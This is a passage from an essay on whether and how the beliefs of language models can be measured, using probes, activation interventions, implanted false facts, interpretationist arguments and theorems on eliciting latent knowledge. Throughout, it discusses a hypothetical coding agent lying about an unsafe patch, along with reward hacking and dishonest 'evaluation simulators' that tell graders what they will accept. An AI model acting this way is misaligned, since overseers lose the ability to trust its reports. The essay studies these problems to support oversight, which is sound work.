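If researchers agree on a family of probes, the layers and positions to read, and the cases to average over, the amount of information that can be read out is well defined, and two laboratories could check each other's figures. Some verdicts also become reasonable. With linear probes, the chess coach's bad advice counts as a mistake unless the network had already nearly sorted positions into won and lost. The joke at the funeral counts as a mistake with any family of probes, because the usable information about a fact is always zero when the input is independent of that fact.

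The choice of probe family remains a convention. Nothing about the agent with two stored bits makes the linear probe's result more correct than the two-layer probe's. Enlarging the family can lower the remaining uncertainty but never raise it, so a developer who wants its incidents classed as mistakes has a motive to prefer small probes, and a critic has a motive to prefer large ones. Errors in either direction matter for safety, since small probes miss facts that the network stores in scrambled form, and large ones overwhelm the overseer with facts that only the probe computed.

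One could avoid a cut-off by reporting how much each of several increasingly large families of probes can read. Pimentel and colleagues called in 2020 for a rigorous measure of "ease of extraction", and warned that counting a probe's layers would not provide it, since a single hidden layer can represent practically any function if it is wide enough. With such a measure, knowledge would come in degrees, and the agent that has stored a ⊕ b would know about the fault more fully than the agent that has stored only a and b. That seems right as a description, but a standard that requires *all* of the reasons still needs a cut-off.

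Even if researchers agreed perfectly on which family of probes to use, they would only get a list of readable facts, without knowing which ones the model believes. In the film-review experiments, probes could read both the tone of the review and Alice's opinion. This may be enough for part of DeepMind's purpose. An overseer who wants to see every factor that might lie behind an output can use a list that includes Alice's opinion without deciding whose opinion it is. But to tell whether the agent lied about its patch, the overseer has to know whether the agent took "safe" or "unsafe" to be true, and can't learn that from a list that contains both. The least arbitrary family of probes might be the one that the network itself supplies, so that a fact counts as known if the later layers use it. Testing whether they do takes a different kind of experiment, in which researchers change the activations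 and watch the output.

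## Knowledge as a state the model relies on

A network can contain information without using it. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, as Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), but the snow doesn't know which animals passed. A stricter proposal is that a network believes a statement only if some internal state marks the statement as true and the network relies on that mark when producing text. The probe that gave "unsafe" for the coding agent's patch would then have found a belief only if the activations it read also affected what the agent did, for example by making it add a warning.

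Herrmann and Levinstein develop this proposal in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model cannot collect winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers can read and change every number in a network, and nobody has comparable access to a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for belief inside the network, as a tag (true, false or some degree of confidence) that the model attaches to sentences, and they set four conditions for such a tag.

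### The four conditions

*Accuracy* means that the tags are mostly right on questions where the researchers know the answer and would expect the model to know it too. If the tags are yes or no, the researchers count the correct ones. If the tags are probabilities, they can use a rule such as the Brier score, which gives a penalty of (1 − p)² for assigning probability p to a true statement and p² for assigning it to a false one. Beliefs should help explain why the model performs well, and mostly false ones would not. Some beliefs can still be false. Someone interpreting an unknown language has to assume at first that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy.

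Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth, because researchers can test it only on settled questions, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to confirm online. For example, Herrmann and Levinstein report that adding negated sentences to a set of common facts cut the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes classified one set of sentences accurately, but their answers were not logically consistent.

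The second condition is *coherence*. As in contrast-consistent search, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same tag as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the tags should also cover compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can check coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model gives "even" and "odd" probabilities that sum to one. A tag can easily be coherent without being accurate. For example, a tag for what would be true if Napoleon had won at Waterloo could be perfectly coherent and wrong about much of the nineteenth century.

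*Uniformity* means that one way of reading the tags works across subjects. Researchers measure it by training a probe on one subject, such as cities, and testing it on another, such as arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject would in some sense have beliefs, but nobody could find them in a new subject, where an overseer most needs them. Whether the tags count as uniform also depends on the tools used to read them. If models regularly processed complex sentences at later layers than simple ones, a method that accounted for this could work everywhere even though a probe at one layer would not.

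*Use* means that the model relies on the tag in a way appropriate for a belief. Suppose someone is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers switch the model's tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, its advice should get worse.

### Changing the activations

An experiment of this kind is called an intervention, and it usually starts from a probe. The probe supplies a truth direction θ. Researchers run the model on a prompt up to a chosen layer and stop. They take the activation h at the last position of the prompt and replace it with

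h′ = h + κ · α · θ

where α sets the size of the push and κ is +1 or −1, for a push towards "true" or towards "false". Then they let the remaining layers finish the computation and compare the probabilities of the possible answers with those from an undisturbed run. A large push in any direction will disturb a network, so *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the effect on correct answers with the effect on random words:

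effect = Δ log p(correct answer) − Δ log p(random words)

Only the difference counts as evidence that the model uses the direction to represent truth.

Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a well-known experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to predict the state of the board from its activations. When they changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on square e4 to the pattern for a white one, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. The probes had shown only that the activations vary with the board, but this intervention showed that the network uses them to choose its moves.

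A probe can read truth from a model's activations along a direction that the model doesn't rely on. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or as a matter of ethics, mainly on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on one kind of statement worked well on the others, but they were close to chance when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data together did well everywhere, so a general truth direction does exist. But pushing the activations along it made the model slightly worse at giving correct answers, while pushing them along directions that worked for only one kind of statement raised the model's confidence in correct answers. The general direction meets the uniformity condition, but the model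 doesn't seem to use it. The model does seem to use the specific directions, which fail the uniformity condition. An overseer who wants one reading for all subjects would therefore choose a different direction from one who wants the reading that the model relies on.

Interventions also have limits. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an intervention that moved a model towards "yes" in an empty conversation and towards "no" after a long one about chakras. Chalmers discusses an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, which looks like a changed belief, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed one way the model reaches an answer and left others unchanged.

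The effect a belief should have on a model's output depends on what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, and that nobody has a good overall account of how a language model arrives at its output. Suppose researchers push the coding agent's activations from "unsafe" to "safe". If the agent is honest, a warning should disappear from its report. If it is lying, it has already written "safe", so the report may not change even though the agent relies on its belief to decide what to hide. A missing effect is therefore hardest to interpret when the agent is lying, which is the case that worries overseers most.

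### Partial belief

All four conditions come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. They give no threshold and no way to weigh the conditions against each other, so borderline cases are unavoidable. For example, a tag might be right 90% of the time, work for simple sentences but not compound ones, work for geography and chemistry but not law, and change about half of the outputs it should. On this account, there is no further fact about whether the tag is really a belief. People are not perfectly coherent either, and we still find it useful to say that they have beliefs.

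Degrees need not make belief unmeasurable. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that a belief should survive alongside everything else the believer has not ruled out. A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the Oslo belief more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as

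γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of all x)

where x ranges over the other statements that the model does not disbelieve and t is the threshold for belief. To estimate Pr(P | x), they applied a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". Across twelve models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. The probabilities were also close to coherent, with a median correction of between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject.

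The measure predicts some behaviour. When a user kept challenging the model, less stable beliefs moved more on average than more stable ones of similar probability in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. The threshold t is somewhat arbitrary, though. Dies and colleagues set it to the lowest probability among the statements that the probe had already classed as believed, which can be as low as a third with three classes (true, false and neither). A graded score may be enough to predict whether a model will back down, but to call "the patch is safe" a lie, an overseer has to decide whether the agent believed otherwise.

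### Picking out the right representation

A network may hold many representations that resemble beliefs but are not its own. The coding agent might keep track of what the user thinks the patch does, what a security reviewer would notice, what an attacker would try, and what would happen under a design it has rejected. A tool that reports the agent's beliefs has to pick out the statements the agent itself takes to be true.

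Testing the tool on easy cases may not reveal that it reports the wrong representation. Suppose the agent models a very good reviewer, whose opinion matches its own on every patch that humans can check. A tool that has learned to report the reviewer's opinion will get a perfect score in training. It will go wrong on a patch that would fool the reviewer but not the agent, which is the kind of patch the overseer wanted the tool for. The error comes from accurately reporting the wrong representation, and doesn't require the tool to deceive people or tell them what they expect to hear. The same could happen if the agent's verdict emerged from several parts of the network that sometimes produce conflicting results, and the tool reported the result of a part that usually matches the final verdict.

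The use condition helps here only if the test is specific enough. The agent also uses its model of the reviewer, for instance when wording the report, so an intervention that changed the wording could have acted on either representation. The test would need to show that changing the agent's own belief alters the code it writes, while changing the imagined reviewer's opinion alters only the presentation. Designing such a test requires a fairly detailed idea of what the agent is doing.

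Hofweber and colleagues distinguish beliefs from other representations by whether being false makes them defective. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made an error, but someone who only imagines it has not. On this view, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate representation of the world, because its internal states serve their purpose whenever they help predict the next word, whether or not they are true. Later training with human feedback can reward truthful answers, and truth can then become part of the states' purpose.

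This gives a principled reason why an imagined reviewer's opinion is not the agent's belief, but it is hard to apply to a particular activation. Raters reward answers for being helpful or concise as well as true, so training may have produced a state for a mixture of these reasons. The answer also depends on a network's history, so two networks with identical weights could have different beliefs, and no experiment on the finished networks would reveal the difference. DeepMind's definition of an intrinsic reason has a similar feature.

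### Implanting false facts

Researchers can study belief by choosing a false fact and training a model to accept it. They then know what the new belief should be and can check how far the model behaves as if the belief were genuine. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts, one at a time, on Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true, had another model write 40,000 documents from that world, and trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, with persuasive instructions in the prompt and with direct edits to the weights.

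They tested *generality*, *robustness* and *internal representation*. For generality, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F, should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and the belief should also affect its estimate of a bakery's equipment budget. For robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. For internal representation, they trained a truth probe on unrelated general knowledge and checked whether it classed the implanted claim as true and the original one as false.

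Direct edits did badly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks and even passed the truth probe, but they often gave the fact up when challenged. Models trained on documents mostly passed all three kinds of test. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a fact was true, it did well on direct questions but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, so simple pretence does not explain the trained models' results. Together, the tests can therefore distinguish belief from this kind of pretence, which a truth probe alone could not reliably do.

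Slocum and colleagues used a stricter probe to look for any linear difference between false implanted facts and true ones. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and tested the probe on each fact after training it on the other 59. The results for document training depended heavily on how plausible the false fact was.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Belief under challenge | Stricter probe |
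|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly holds | Detects none |
| False version of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly holds | Detects two of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly holds | Detects all |
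| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fails | Detects all |

The probability that the unmodified model gave to the false answers in a multiple-choice test predicted how well a fact could be implanted, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most measures. The model's rating of a fact's plausibility, on a scale from one to ten, predicted this less well.

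The gravity example is a borderline case. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This could be one weak belief or two conflicting ones, and the tests do not show which description is better. The subtle errors are harder to classify than they look, because a difference that a probe detects may not be disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe detected this.

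In a successor from November 2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid a separate training run for each fact. They trained one eight-billion-parameter model to believe whatever statement appears in a special tag at the start of its prompt. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact without citing the tag. On simple questions about facts it had never seen in training, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. They also translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms came up often when the original model processed a false statement in the tag, but in the trained model they were no more common for false statements than for true ones. The trained model was still easier to argue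 out of its beliefs than models trained on a single fact.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, and the success rate rose further. They warn that this makes the measure less trustworthy, since the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more firmly. The same concern applies to oversight generally. If a model is trained on feedback that depends on a test of belief, training may change its test results without changing the belief.

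A belief may pass every test of depth without the model relying on it. *Reward hacking* is exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored to get good marks without doing the task. Models that learn to do this often start misbehaving in unrelated ways, but a prompt during training that calls the exploits acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief would have the same effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then endorsed this view in direct questions, related tasks and debates. But after it learned to cheat on coding problems, it scored higher on misalignment (0.37 to 0.55 across training runs) than models that had not seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

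If a belief is partly defined by its effect on later learning, this model had at most part of the belief. But the result could have other explanations. "Reward hacking is acceptable" is closer to a value than to a fact about cakes, and Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour. In a control experiment, documents that tied reward hacking to particular ethical stances did steer what the model learned later, so the method can work when it adds a new association without having to overturn an old one. Either way, the usual tests had not distinguished a belief that would shape later training as intended from one that would not.

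In these experiments, belief seems measurable in the way that physical fitness is. Different tests often give the same result, the results vary systematically with the plausibility of the fact, and some cases are clear. But tests can also give different results, just as someone can swim well and run poorly, and there is no single correct way to combine them into one score.

### A log of a model's thoughts

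Chalmers proposes a research programme to find such states. He calls it *propositional interpretability*, after the philosopher's term "propositional attitude", which means a stance such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence towards a statement. Researchers would need to identify these attitudes as well as the concepts active in a network, because "kill" and "humans" could be part of a plan to kill humans or of a rule against it. It also matters whether the network expects a war or wants one. The long-term goal is *thought logging*, a system that takes an AI's full computational state and lists the AI's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. An extended version would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that supported it, which would bring the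 log close to the list of reasons that the parity standard requires.

Such a log needs a theory of what determines an internal state's meaning. Most existing theories appeal to information (what normally causes the state) or use (what the state causes), and Chalmers expects a good theory to need both. Probes correspond to information and interventions to use. Current methods supply only pieces of a log. Each probe covers only a statement that researchers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a few active features out of millions, can find features that researchers didn't specify, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but these mostly represent concepts rather than whole statements. A model's written reasoning is in sentences, but they may describe its internal processing inaccurately or incompletely.

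Chalmers raises several difficulties himself. A system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a complete log would be infinite and someone would have to decide which attitudes are worth recording. Nobody has a complete theory of mental content, and there may not be one. Many philosophers think that content depends on surroundings. On a planet where a different liquid fills the oceans, a physical duplicate of a person would think about that liquid, not water. If so, a log based on the network alone would have to leave something out or stick to descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". And where a model's verdict changes with the prompt, the model may have no stable belief to log.

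He avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by using a broader notion of attitude, on which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. This makes the programme easier to start, but it does not determine what belongs in the log. He thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes over which is the real one are at least partly verbal. The coding agent could then believe, in one sense of "believe" but not in another, that its patch was unsafe. Each sense might give a definite log, and anyone applying the parity standard would have to say which one the overseer should read.

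## Knowledge as the best explanation of what the model does

We usually infer what people believe from what they do, and rarely by looking inside their heads. If a colleague takes an umbrella, we assume that she wants to stay dry and conclude that she expects rain. Some philosophers hold a view called *interpretationism*, on which believing something just is behaving in ways that are best explained by ascribing that belief, together with suitable desires. What happens inside the system matters only indirectly. On this view, "What does the model know?" has one correct answer if one explanation of the model's behaviour is better than all the others.

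### Can two interpretations fit equally well?

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known reason to doubt that there is a single best explanation. In 1960, he imagined a linguist translating an unknown language. The speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "attached part of a rabbit" also fits if the linguist adjusts the translations of words such as "same" and "another" to match. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

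Donald Davidson extended the problem to belief. An interpreter has to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time, since a strange remark may express a strange belief or use words in an unusual way. Davidson's remedy was the principle of charity, which is to interpret speakers as mostly right and mostly consistent. The philosopher Piers Rawling explains that Davidson didn't think this would leave only one interpretation, and that there may be infinitely many that respect charity and account for the behaviour. Davidson thought this was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. That is less reassuring if the interpretations differ in more than notation, for example if one makes the coding agent's report a lie and another makes it an honest error.

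Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), imagines that we want to know what a man called Karl believes, desires and means. His later *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) restate the task as working out the facts about Karl as a person from the facts about him as a physical system. One constraint is a version of charity, on which Karl should believe and desire roughly what we would in his place. Another is that his beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational. Lewis was the least willing of these philosophers to accept that different solutions could be equally good. He thought that if two quite different solutions met every known constraint perfectly, this would show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

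Daniel Dennett described the *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It works well for chess programs, whose moves are much easier to predict from the goal of winning than from the code. For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail. He accepted that two interpreters could ascribe different beliefs to the same system and predict it about equally well, with no deeper fact to settle who was right.

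The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* concludes that there can "never be one unique, correct way" of determining meanings and beliefs. That conclusion fits Quine better than Lewis, who had more constraints and hoped to find others. But Lewis's constraints are hard to apply to a neural network, because while we have some idea what we would believe in Karl's place, we have little idea what we would believe after training on trillions of words.

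### Language models as agents

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs on this view. For an interpretationist, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals, so a system cannot have one without the other. A network could represent the world accurately and still have no beliefs if its behaviour were too disorganised to serve any goals.

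Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a program that only writes text can still act, because much human action now takes place in text and a person who could only write would still have beliefs. They cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the other role. Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They divide a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes a certain function is broken and wants to meet the user's specification.

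Sceptics reply that these explanations fit less well than they seem to. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, without real deliberation. An agent's apparent goals may then come from a mix of its training data, later feedback and the user's instructions, and no single set of desires would explain what it does. Murray Shanahan and others point out that small changes in wording can produce very different outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, but leave the question open.

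They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its changing statements might be lies. The second reply shows how much freedom an interpreter has. If a model tells one user that a patch is safe and another that the same patch is unsafe, an interpreter can assume either that it wants to tell the truth and changes its mind, or that its belief stays the same and it tells people what they want to hear.

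### Trading belief against desire

The same freedom exists when a system's behaviour is perfectly stable. Suppose a company uses a language model to review patches, and the reviewer rejects one. Accepting the patch would bring a benefit of 1 whether or not it has a flaw, and a flaw would cost L. If the reviewer gives a flaw the probability p and maximises expected value, then accepting the patch is worth

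V = 1 − pL

and rejecting it is worth 0. The reviewer rejects the patch if pL is greater than 1. This happens with a 50% chance of a flaw that costs 4, where V = 1 − 2 = −1. But a 10% chance of a flaw that costs 20 also gives V = −1. On the first interpretation, the reviewer thinks the patch is as likely to be flawed as not. On the second, it thinks the patch is probably fine but is very cautious.

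Watching the reviewer assess patches with larger benefits would not help, because on both interpretations it accepts the patch once the benefit exceeds 2. That reveals the product pL but neither factor. The overseer has to change what happens if there is a flaw, while leaving everything else the same. Suppose the company promises the reviewer R points if it accepts the patch and a flaw turns up. Then

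V = 1 − p(L − R)

A reviewer that expects a flaw with 50% probability starts accepting the patch when R passes 2, and one that expects a flaw with 10% probability starts when R passes 10. The overseer already knows that pL = 2, so it can work out both p and L from the switching point. We can infer people's beliefs from the odds at which they will bet in much the same way.

The method assumes that a point is worth the same to the reviewer whether or not a flaw occurs. This may be false. If a flaw took down the company's systems, the reviewer might have no use for points, and if its training had punished it heavily for missed flaws, it might care more about what happens after one. Suppose it gives a flaw only a 10% chance but, compared with the first reviewer, values everything that happens after a flaw five times as much and everything that happens without one 5/9 as much. The table gives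 the value of accepting the patch on each interpretation.

| Points promised in case of a flaw (R) | 50% chance, cost 4 | 10% chance, cost 20 | 10% chance, values depend on whether there is a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |

The first and last columns match for every possible R. The reason is that expected utility is a sum of products,

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(s, a)

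where s ranges over the possible states of the world and a is an action. If an interpreter multiplies the probability of a state by some number and divides the value of everything that happens in that state by the same number, the sum doesn't change, and so neither does any choice. The interpreter only has to make sure that the new probabilities add up to one. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that choices which satisfy certain axioms determine a unique set of probabilities. His proof depends on treating the value of a prize as the same in every state.

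The overseer could use the principle of charity to break the tie. If anyone who read the code would put the chance of a flaw at about 50%, that is the better figure to ascribe to the model. But for patches that no human can check, the overseer doesn't know what a reasonable reader would conclude. The overseer could also consider all the reasonable interpretations and look for feedback that suits each of them.

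The overseer can also change the chance of a flaw instead of the stakes. Suppose it tells the reviewer that someone has planted flaws in a fraction r of a batch of patches, and offers no points. The reviewer in the first column accepts a patch from this batch if r is below 1/4, the one in the second if r is below 1/20, and the one in the last if r is below 1/28. This separates all three interpretations, but the overseer has to assume that the reviewer believes what it is told and still has the same values.

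### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, extend this kind of reasoning from one probability to a whole model of the world. A causal model consists of variables, arrows that show which ones directly affect which, and the probabilities that go with the arrows. It predicts what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that is told about such a change and has to choose a good policy without further training. They prove that, in almost all environments, an agent's best policies for a sufficiently large set of changes determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility.

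In the proof, an observer considers a mixture of two changes, one happening with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, then varies q and notes where the agent's best decision switches. Each switching point gives an equation for the unknown probabilities, as the planted flaws did. If the agent's policies fall short of the best ones by at most a small δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities are roughly proportional to δ, and some weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. To judge their risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases affect symptoms.

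The assumptions are strong. The agent has to adapt to changes in every variable in the environment, including hidden ones. The best decision has to depend on the environment, since otherwise a fixed rule would do. The observer has to know the agent's utility function, which rules out explaining the same behaviour by different combinations of beliefs and desires. And the agent's decision must not affect the variables on which its utility depends. An image classifier meets this condition, but a coding agent that edits a program and then runs it does not.

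A related theorem does cover agents that change their surroundings. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues study agents that pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals. If such an agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible one, its choices determine the probability P of each transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

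For a transition with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent, the bound is about 0.71 with two sub-goals and 0.1 with 51. The method is to give the agent choices between two incompatible goals and infer from its first move which is easier to reach. An agent that optimizes only for the next step need not have learned any of these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

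Richens and colleagues claim only that a capable agent's policy encodes a world model, which doesn't establish that the agent's beliefs are determinate. They don't claim that the agent uses this model to plan, and they explicitly make no deeper claims about what it knows. As with a powerful probe, the procedure that extracts the model contributes to the result. An interpretationist could fill the gap by arguing that true beliefs about the environment best explain why the agent performs so well. However, that argument covers only true beliefs, and an overseer also needs to know about false ones, such as a trading system's belief that its illegal trades were legitimate.

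Richens and colleagues also describe a version that could recover false beliefs. If the agent acts almost optimally according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, accurate or not. But this version assumes that the agent has a definite world model, which is the point in dispute.

### Two world models, one record of behaviour

Overseers usually see how a system behaves in a few settings, not after every possible change to its environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what can be inferred from such limited observations. Following Dennett, they treat an AI *as if* it had beliefs, and represent those beliefs by a causal model that need not correspond to anything inside the AI. They assume that the AI maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where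 it was observed.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit everything anyone has observed but make different predictions for these patients.

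| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models differ about people whose blood pressure would naturally be at another level, and no one has seen how these people respond to treatment once a drug has changed their blood pressure. An AI that believes the first model will choose B for the new patients, and an AI that believes the second will choose A, although the two AIs have behaved identically so far.

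The record does narrow the possibilities. The advantage the AI assigns to B over A for the new patients must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer can sometimes rule out a decision completely, and can do so more easily if the blood pressure the drug produces was already common among the original patients. Observations from further environments also help. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not what, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

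Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, however long people observe it. For example, the overseer of a loan-approval model might want to know whether the model believes the results of its decision would have been different if the applicant had belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour in the observed environment is compatible with the answer "no difference" and with a range of other answers.

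All these results assume that the observer can see what the AI is trying to achieve. If its real goal could be anything, its behaviour puts no limit on its preferences in a new setting. If its real goal is at least 90% likely to be met whenever the measured one is, the range for the advantage of B over A widens only to between −0.64 and 0.82. An observer who knows only part of an AI's desires can therefore still learn something about its beliefs. These results do not conflict with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which requires good performance after every change. Someone who oversees a coding agent has records of ordinary use and some tests, which is much closer to what Bellot and colleagues describe.

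### Elicitation when beliefs are definite

Even if an AI system had perfectly definite beliefs, people might not be able to train it to report them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study the problem of training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about matters that its developers cannot observe. They represent the environment by a causal model M\* and the agent's beliefs by a second causal model, Mᴬ. If someone asks about a variable Y, the answer y is honest when

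Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every alternative ŷ

with all the probabilities taken from Mᴬ. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, while a truthful answer is one that is correct in M\*. A football referee who wrongly believes that someone has bribed his linesmen may ignore their accurate reports and make an honest but untruthful call.

This definition gives clear answers where the reviewer's behaviour did not. If the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance of a flaw, "safe" is the only honest answer, and at 50% either answer is honest. The definition also discards information, since "safe" is the only honest answer at both 10% and 49%, though an overseer might want to treat those two patches very differently. Friedl and colleagues note that a question could instead ask for the agent's degree of confidence, which would need a different definition of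 honesty.

Two assumptions make the agent's beliefs well defined. First, M\* and Mᴬ contain the same variables, so every question about the world is also a question about something in the agent's model. If the agent had no variable for the subject of a question, it would be unclear what an honest answer could be. Second, the agent is never wrong about what it observes. Given its observations, Mᴬ then yields a probability for every possible answer.

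Friedl and colleagues use Richens and Everitt's theorem to argue that Mᴬ comes close to M\* as the agent becomes more capable. Their argument treats the model that an observer could recover from the agent's policies as the agent's own view of the world, a step that Richens and colleagues avoid. It is also subject to the theorem's restrictions, although Friedl and colleagues report that Ceriscioli and Mohan have partly extended the theorem to agents whose decisions affect their environment. If the argument is right, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, and developers could then hope to produce honesty by rewarding correct answers.

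But someone or something has to judge which answers are correct. Suppose a human engineer grades a model's assessments of code. If the engineer sometimes makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, the model scores highest by giving the answer the engineer is likely to accept, even when it believes otherwise. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent that performs optimally in such training is dishonest, and they call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*.

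Their impossibility theorem concerns the more favourable case in which the engineer makes no mistakes during training. Consider two goals:

- Give the answer that is most likely to be true.
- Give the answer that the engineer would give.

On the training examples, the same answers achieve both goals, so an agent with either goal performs optimally. The two agents answer differently only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, as with the tool that reports an imagined reviewer's opinion. If the training method could produce any agent that performs optimally on the training examples, it could produce one with the second goal. Adding more examples that the engineer judges correctly doesn't rule this out if the engineer would still misjudge some other example.

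The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that dishonesty is possible after such training, but not that it is likely. It depends mainly on the assumption that the training method does not favour any agent over another that performs equally well. Real training methods probably do favour some solutions over others, and the theorem would not apply to one that happened to favour honest agents. But developers would need a reason other than good marks in training to think that theirs did, because the evaluation simulator gets the same marks.

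In the example, the agent assigns a definite probability to the subtle flaw in the code, and only one answer is honest. The engineer still cannot tell from the training answers whether the agent will give that answer, so the difficulty doesn't come from vagueness in what the agent believes. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback based on the agent's internal workings as a possible remedy, but developers would then have to check a belief detector on code that the engineer cannot judge.

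## Different answers from the same model in different settings

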